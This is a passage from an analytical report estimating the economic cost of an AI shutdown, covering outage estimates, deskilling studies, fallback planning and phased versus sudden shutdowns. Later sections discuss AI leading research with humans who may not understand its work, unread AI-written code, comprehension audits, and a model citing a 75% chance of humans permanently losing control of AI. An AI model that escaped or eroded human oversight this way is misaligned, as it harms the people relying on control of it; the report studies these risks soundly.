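| Lost work, after catching up | 1.6 | 30 | 270 |
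| Knock-on losses | 0.3 | 6 | 54 |
| Private use | 0.25 | 7.5 | 92 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **44** | **415** |
| All inputs low to all inputs high | 0.4–13 | 14–190 | 140–1,500 |

The ends of each range are unlikely, because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, I think the central figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best.

### Why a year does not cost 365 days

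A one-year shutdown is estimated to cost about 190 times as much as a one-day shutdown. Multiplying the one-day total by 365 would give about $800 billion, nearly twice the one-year estimate.

Most of the difference comes from lost work. Only 250 of the year's 365 days are working days. The disruption factor also falls from 2 to 0.8 as firms adjust, which cuts the daily loss by 60%. However, people can make up 40% of the work lost in a one-day shutdown but none of the work lost in a year-long one, which raises the year's loss relative to the day's. Together, these factors make the year's loss of work about 167 times the one-day loss (250 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6). The estimate scales the loss from private use by calendar days only because nobody has asked households about losing AI for a day or a year.

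USC CREATE's *Power Outage Economic Tool (POET)*, the blackout model behind the Chicago figures in the first section, avoids the multiplication by simulating interruptions of one, three and 14 days separately. Its researchers surveyed customers about how they would respond to an outage, then used the answers to set up a model of 38 industries. A similar survey about AI would replace the guessed disruption factors with data.

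The one-year figure also leaves out some effects that a shutdown of a day or a month would hardly cause. Some firms would run out of cash and close. Data centre construction would probably slow or stop, and people who lost their jobs would spend less. Measured GDP could then fall by much more than 1%, at least until employers put the workers and materials to other uses.

### A wider shutdown

Suppose the order also covers the machine learning inside fraud filters, delivery planning, demand forecasts and similar systems. These systems run without a person, so their value can't be estimated from time savings. The loss depends on how much of the economy stops when they stop, and every 1% of GDP that stops for a working day costs $1.24 billion.

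Only the 35% figure below is based on evidence. It is the fall in Chile's economic activity on the day of its blackout, and it serves as a pessimistic limit. The other figures are guesses, which fall with time because banks and shippers could go back to fixed rules and manual planning. Losses are in billions of dollars, with the same deductions for catching up.

| Length | Extra output that stops (low, central, high) | Extra loss | Total, with hosted models |
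|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2%, 10%, 35% | 1.2, 7.4, 33 | 1.7, 9.6, 45 |
| Thirty days | 1%, 4%, 20% | 21, 94, 520 | 35, 138, 710 |
| One year | 0.3%, 1%, 5% | 93, 310, 1,550 | 230, 720, 3,100 |

Under these guesses, the wider order costs more than four times as much as the narrow one on the first day but less than twice as much over a year.

Better estimates would need data that companies hold but don't publish. Banks would have to report what share of payments they would refuse without machine learning, what share they would let through unchecked, and how long they would need to bring back older rules. Shippers and supermarkets would have to provide comparable figures for deliveries and stock. Someone would also have to identify the machine learning inside purchased software.

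With those answers, an analyst could trace the effects from one industry to the next. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a model that does this for cyberattacks. The model calculates how reduced capacity in one sector affects the sectors that depend on it, and recovery times can differ by sector.

If banks let payments through unchecked and thieves take $1 billion, the money changes hands but output doesn't fall. Most people would still want to know about the theft, so an estimate should report fraud losses separately from lost output.

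### A checklist, and the outages of November 2026

After a run of technology failures in November 2026, the consultancy Anderson Economic Group (AEG) put US losses at more than $6 billion in a much-quoted estimate and called the month the second-costliest of the century, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). Few of the losses had much to do with AI, although Microsoft's Copilot was among the services that failed. The estimate is still good for practice because other people also estimated the cost of the same events.

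The last column of the checklist is based on two press summaries that give more detail. *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, divides the total between a Microsoft outage and a nationwide grounding of flights on November 13. *Τσουχτερός ο λογαριασμός για τη Microsoft μετά το ψηφιακό «έμφραγμα»* (2026), from the Greek site Madata.GR, covers AEG's earlier figure for the Microsoft outage alone.

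| Check | What to look for | AEG's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems, where and for how long | Two events; US and worldwide totals are easy to confuse |
| Fallback | What people could use instead | Not stated |
| Catching up | A deduction for work done later | Not stated |
| Transfers | One firm's loss that is another's gain | Not stated |
| Share prices | Kept apart from lost output | Apparently excluded |
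| Deaths and safety | Reported separately | Not reported |
| Uncertainty | A range and the inputs behind it | Single figures |

AEG estimated that the Microsoft outage cost about $7 billion worldwide and that the grounding cost $1.9 billion. It put the US cost of the two together at $6.1 billion, which leaves $4.2 billion for the Microsoft outage in the United States. Adding the $7 billion to the $1.9 billion would give about $8.9 billion, nearly 50% more than the US total, because the $7 billion includes costs in other countries.

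The number of people affected is just as uncertain. 中财网 mentions about 420 million, and Madata.GR up to 51 million workers. Divided among them, the $7 billion is $17 per person for the larger group and $137 for the smaller. At $50 an hour, $137 is nearly three hours of work, which is believable for someone who spends the day in email and meetings. It would be far too much for a typical user who could phone instead.

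Workarounds were widely available during the Microsoft outage, according to insurance analysts at CyberCube cited in Howard (2026), *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*. Severe disruption lasted about 18 hours, longer than the usual waiting periods in insurance policies, yet CyberCube thought insurers would most likely pay less than $100 million. The highest estimate, from the broker Acrisure, was $700 million. Those sums are between 1% and 10% of AEG's worldwide figure. Insurers exclude too many losses for this to show that AEG was wrong, but it does suggest that many firms were delayed without losing much revenue they could claim for.

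Catching up on lost activity afterwards could greatly reduce the cost. The economist Kevin Sylwester told SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026) that the overall effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day, and doubted that it would show up in national statistics six months later. If AEG made no deduction for this, applying the recovery rates from Wu's traders and Chile's blackout would reduce the $4.2 billion to between $2.1 billion and $3.1 billion. The grounding is left at $1.9 billion because stranded passengers can't recover their lost time, though airlines may recover some of the fares. The total would then be $4 billion to $5 billion.

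Microsoft's losses from the outage can include transfers to its customers. *We Let the World Down* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, said the outage would cost the company more than $200 million in revenue, and that a CNBC reporter estimated nearly $500 million. Microsoft also owes credits to business customers. Madata.GR reports that they can claim half of the month's fee for affected services if the outage lasted more than 7.2 hours, and all of it after 36 hours. For a firm that pays $1,000 a month, the half-fee credit would move $500 from Microsoft to the firm. Adding the credits to the customers' lost work would count part of the damage twice.

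Falls in share prices can be much larger than all the other losses in an estimate. Microsoft's shares fell by $11.74 on the day Althoff spoke, which, with roughly 7.4 billion shares, cut the company's market value by about $87 billion. That is more than fourteen times AEG's US estimate. Ehsan points out that the fall can't be tied to Althoff's remarks, since nobody has said what time he made them. Even a fall that an outage did cause would mostly reflect investors' expectations about future profits, some of which would go to competitors. The drop in an AI shutdown could be enormous, and a headline figure that added it to lost output would be close to meaningless.

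A range would have helped with the grounding too. The US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the grounding had cost the economy "billions of dollars", according to Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost ‘Billions of Dollars,’ Duffy Says* (2026). That is roughly consistent with $1.9 billion, but equally consistent with $5 billion.

AEG's figure is therefore best treated as a rough upper estimate of lost working time and travel, unless its full method already subtracts the work that people caught up on. The comparison with natural disasters needs more caution. 中财网 gives AEG's inflation-adjusted cost of the 2003 blackout as $10.7 billion, but the ranking of such events is meaningful only if the same method produced every figure.

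The shutdown estimate in this section does better on most of the checks but fails one because it omits deaths and injuries. These could matter more than the economic cost if hospitals or emergency dispatchers had come to depend on hosted models. They need a separate count of the people harmed, based on drills and a register of essential services.

### The cost before any benefit

All of these totals are gross, meaning they don't subtract the harm that a shutdown might prevent, which is the reason for ordering one. If a dangerous system might cause $500 billion of damage and a thirty-day shutdown would prevent it, the shutdown would be worth its central cost of $44 billion once the chance of that damage exceeded about 9%. The threshold would be about 3% at the low end of the cost range ($14 billion) and 38% at the high end ($190 billion).

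## How the cost of a shutdown changes as adoption grows

AI use is still growing, and the cost of a shutdown can grow faster or slower than use does. Suppose AI takes part in work worth $100 million a day (V), and fallbacks can't replace 20% of that value (s). The direct loss, V × s, is $20 million a day. If use doubles and s stays at 20%, the loss doubles to $40 million a day. If s also rises to 40%, the loss quadruples to $80 million a day.

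Plotted against AI use, the cost of a shutdown is a straight line if s is constant. The line bends upwards if s rises with use. If s falls because fallbacks improve as AI spreads, the line flattens and could even turn down.

So far, US data fit the straight line. Assisted hours grew by about half between late 2024 and spring 2026, while s hardly changed. The survey of time savings gave an s of 0.26 for the second quarter of 2026 and 0.28 for August, and the same calculation gives about 0.25 for late 2024.

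This is good evidence that reliance is still shallow, at least according to the people doing the work. But they are guessing, and people who have lost a skill may not know it yet.

### Skills people lose or never learn

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) compares Chinese secondary students who took up generative AI with those who never did, using up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores fell by 24% in the high-school entrance exam and 18% in the college entrance exam, and those losses took about two years to appear in full.

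The exam was the closest these students came to an AI shutdown. Judged only by their homework, they would have appeared to be improving.

Students chose when to start using AI, so part of the fall may come from students who turned to it as they lost interest in school. About four in five users finished their homework so quickly that AI had probably done it for them, and these users accounted for most of the losses. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

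Experiments can remove the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI, though the ones so far are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues randomly gave some people a chatbot for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, the chatbot group solved 71% of the remaining problems and the others solved 77%. In a reading test with 168 people, the figures were 76% and 89%.

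Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and didn't pay more for correct answers, so some of the gap may be impatience that would pass within hours. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that such experiments don't establish lasting skill loss. But cheaper AI could make the problem more common. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

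The evidence on experienced workers is much weaker. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that when 19 experienced Polish doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the colonoscopy study, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

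A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. The margin of error allows for a moderate decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

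Skill loss has a simple effect on s. If people's unaided output falls by a fraction d, then:

**New s = 1 − (1 − old s) × (1 − d)**

Suppose people can now produce 72% of their usual output without AI, so s is 0.28. If they lose 20% of their unaided ability, their output without AI falls to 58% (0.72 × 0.8) and s rises to 0.42. An 8% loss, equal to the gap in the fractions experiment, would raise s to 0.34.

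If young people never learn some skills, the effect on the whole economy would take much longer to appear. If about 3% of workers are new each year, people who trained with AI after 2026 will make up 12% of the workforce by 2030. Even if each of them is 20% less able without AI, s would rise only from 0.28 to 0.30. A large increase by 2030 would require experienced workers to lose skills too, or firms to stop keeping people who can do the work.

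### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical case for the upward-bending path. Their model measures skill on a scale from 0 to 1:

**Change in skill = α × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × share of work done by hand − β × skill × share of work delegated to AI**

Here α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Delegation makes them less skilled, which gives them more reason to delegate. In simulations, average skill stays above 0.8 while AI's ability is below 80% of an expert's, but falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 85% and to 0.16 at 90%.

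The feedback is plausible, but the numbers are poorly supported. Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single result, and one of those results comes from the disputed Polish study. For aviation, they treat a test that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of skill.

The four rates of skill loss also differ too much to support a forecast for 2030. If people delegated a task completely, their skill would halve in about eight months at the rate for colonoscopy and 29 years at the rate for pilots. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 had already passed the danger point in March 2023. No collapse in skill is visible yet, but at the slower rates it would be too early to see one.

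### Fewer staff and redesigned work

Cutting staff doesn't always raise s. Suppose AI lets 72 clerks do the work of 100. A firm that keeps all 100 clerks and produces more will lose 28% of its output in a shutdown, and so will a firm that cuts its staff to 72 and produces the same as before.

Layoffs add more to the cost of a shutdown when workers have been taking the time AI saves as leisure, like the Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey. A firm with 100 clerks and unchanged output could get through a shutdown by asking them to work as hard as they used to. Once it lays off 28 of them, it no longer has that spare capacity. The worst case is a task that nobody at the firm does any more, where s approaches 1.

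Evidence that firms are removing their fallbacks is mostly anecdotal, such as the case of the nurses at Ascension who had never charted on paper. Two thirds of US firms that use AI say they use it only to augment tasks, so complete replacement is probably still uncommon. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) predicts that teams will lose more in an outage if AI has replaced their practice or written procedures, but this has not yet been tested.

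AI companies have gone furthest in redesigning work around AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. That person may not know how to do the task alone, or even how Claude did it. There seem to be no comparable figures for ordinary firms.

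### Code that fewer people have read

The best measurements of people becoming less familiar with their own work come from software. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026, counting between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

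People still review most changes, but they comment much less on each line:

| Type of change | Share that another person reviewed | Human comments per line, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | About 80%, unchanged | 46% |
| AI detected | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| From accounts that submit huge numbers of changes | Below 30%, from about 50% | Too few comments to compare reliably |

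The eight-point gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight the figures by contributor, so AI use may not be the cause. The 42 accounts in the last row use automation tools, which may or may not involve AI. If the analysis includes only projects that were active throughout, their review rate is about 40% instead of below 30%.

The lower comment rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become lazy. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, which suggests that each contributor still receives at least as many comments as before. AI may also have made some comments unnecessary by catching simple mistakes first. Comments are only a rough measure of understanding, and private companies may review code differently.

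Code that nobody has read can build up for years without affecting output, and its cost appears only when AI is gone and something breaks. Suppose a bank replaces 20% of its code every year and nobody reads half of the new code. After one year, 10% of the bank's code is unread, and after four years, 30% is.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to find such gaps earlier. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the work would wait until they could. If a quarter of a company's work would fail such an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried this yet.

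### What could make AI easier to replace

Models are becoming more interchangeable, and there is fairly strong evidence that this limits the harm from losing one. When Fable 5 became unavailable, the programmers Hua studied switched to another Claude model with little visible loss. Interchangeability does not help when a shutdown covers every hosted model.

In that case, downloadable models could lower s a great deal if people could keep using their copies. They probably don't lower it much yet, because so few businesses use them.

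People can also keep useful routines they learned from AI, as the customer-support agents did during outages. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it, and still had that advantage a week later. In a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, having used it helped mainly the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

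Law students may benefit too. In a University of Minnesota trial of about 100 students, those who used AI early in a series of tasks did better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Midwest Frontier AI notes that the comparison group also used AI, but only for final editing. There is evidence for retained routines, then, but it comes from people who stayed closely involved in the work, so we can infer little from it about people who hand over whole tasks.

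Planned fallbacks are the most direct way to lower s, but also the least tested. In Park and colleagues' model, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline, though that figure depends on the same doubtful forgetting rates. US reactor operators already have to practise regularly to keep their licences, so rules requiring practice are at least workable.

### Three scenarios for 2030

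The worked estimate put the cost of a thirty-day shutdown in 2026 at $44 billion. The projection below starts from the $36 billion of that cost due to lost work and knock-on losses. It leaves out private use, although the compensation people say they would need to give it up has also risen since 2025.

AI-assisted hours grew by about 30% a year between late 2024 and spring 2026, or by about 15% a year if the lower August reading is right. The share of firms using AI grew faster, by 42% in under eleven months. The scenarios assume growth of 10% or 25% a year for four years, with prices and the size of the economy fixed at 2026 levels.

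| Path | Yearly growth in AI-assisted work | s in 2030 | Cost of thirty days in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 10% | 0.20 | $38 billion |
| Proportional | 25% | 0.28 | $88 billion |
| Faster than proportional | 25% | 0.51 | $160 billion |

On the levelling-off path, adoption slows and firms invest in downloaded models and in practising work without AI. The proportional path continues the pattern since 2024. On the fastest path, people can no longer do 15% of the AI-assisted work by hand and have lost 20% of their ability to do the rest, which gives an s of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.42 = 0.51. This is a severe case, because the evidence that experienced workers lose this much skill is weak.

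To find the assumption that matters most, the next table changes one at a time, starting from the proportional path's $88 billion:

| Assumption | Values tried | Cost of thirty days in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in AI-assisted work | 10% to 50% | $53 billion to $182 billion |
| Share that no fallback replaces | 0.20 to 0.51 | $63 billion to $160 billion |
| Knock-on losses, as a share of lost work | 0% to 50% | $73 billion to $110 billion |

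Growth in use matters most because it has the most room to change. The work that AI now assists would take about 7.4% of all work hours if people did it without AI, so V could still grow more than thirteenfold. An increase in s can multiply the loss by at most three and a half, since s can't exceed 1. But firms can influence s more easily without giving up the benefits of AI, because they can practise their fallbacks while they expand their use.

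### Spotting the faster path early

Output is a poor early indicator, as the Chinese homework scores show. The hours people spend using AI can also mislead. If an agent takes over a job that a person used to do with a chatbot, those hours fall while reliance rises. A fall in hours while business spending on AI rises is worth investigating, though higher prices or heavier use per hour could also explain it.

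The most informative indicator would be how much people can do without AI, measured the same way every year. Riva and colleagues recommend that organisations test this alongside output with AI, and record how well they recover from outages. An employer could give a random sample of staff a normal day's tasks without AI and report the results separately for recent hires and experienced workers. If s were rising, unaided results would fall relative to normal output, probably among recent hires first.

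Such a test doesn't need to be very large. If individual output typically varies by 30% around the average, the rule of thumb from the section on natural experiments gives 16 × (30 ÷ 10)² = 144 people per group to detect a 10% gap. Repeating the test would also check the survey-based s.

### Sudden and phased shutdowns

A phased shutdown withdraws AI in steps, so people can retrain and firms can hire before they lose access. While reliance is shallow, phasing saves little because people can quickly return to their old methods. As reliance deepens, a sudden shutdown causes a larger initial loss and a slower recovery.

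Suppose an imaginary city could eventually get s down to 0.2 after any shutdown. Today a sudden shutdown would start with an s of 0.3 and take a month to reach 0.2. By 2030, AI-assisted work has grown from $100 million to $244 million a day, s starts at 0.6, and recovery takes a year because firms have to train new staff. If s falls steadily, the extra cost of the sudden shutdown is half the initial gap, times the value of the work, times the number of working days:

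- **Today:** ½ × 0.1 × $100 million × 21 = $105 million
- **2030:** ½ × 0.4 × $244 million × 250 = $12.2 billion

AI-assisted work has grown less than two and a half times, but the extra cost of stopping suddenly has grown more than a hundredfold. A phased shutdown could avoid much of that cost, though firms would have to pay for training and for running two systems at once.

But a dangerous system may keep running during a gradual shutdown. If it has a 1% chance each month of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion a month. Phasing it out evenly over a year would still leave about $30 billion of expected harm, assuming the danger falls in proportion to use. If the danger comes from one identifiable model, officials could stop that model at once and phase out the others.

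### Slowing development instead

Delaying new models also reduces the danger, but it too leaves customers worse off. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that, at full speed, gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to research on stronger models and 5% to safety research. The company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that this transition carries a 75% chance of people permanently losing control of AI.

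In the policies Gan prices, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's delay it can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The results below assume that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario:

| Policy | Time without service | Service value lost over two years | Service value lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
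|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Cheapest policy that meets the risk limit | 7.5 months | About half | 4.1% | 8% |
| All spare computing power goes to safety | 30 months | 100% | 13% | 2% |

The five-year losses look small mainly because AI services become far more valuable over time in the model. Full-speed services are worth 13.65 times as much over five years as over the first two. For the cheapest policy, more than 90% of the five-year loss falls in the first two years.

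Gan values a month of service as the square root of the product of its quality and the computing power behind it, so halving the computing power for customers cuts the value of the service by only 29%. Gan also assumes that quality rises tenfold during the 18 months and that full-speed service resumes once the most advanced AI arrives. Gan doesn't count the lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit to customers.

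The model counts the value of the missing service but leaves out fallbacks, knock-on losses, lost skills and the time people need to adjust, so these percentages don't estimate what a shutdown would cost the economy. Its lowest-cost policy cuts customers off completely for seven and a half months. If every provider did that at once, all hosted AI models would suddenly shut down, and the costs the model omits could be large.

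In the model, growth in computing power alone doubles the value of a month's service every year. If a long interruption is necessary, this is a reason to act early, because the same interruption costs twice as much a year later. Gan also considers a gentler pause, in which the company stops developing stronger models for a year but keeps serving the existing ones that customers rely on. Customers would wait a year longer for better models. At the start of the 18 months, this pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, although it breaks the scenario's monthly risk limit later on.
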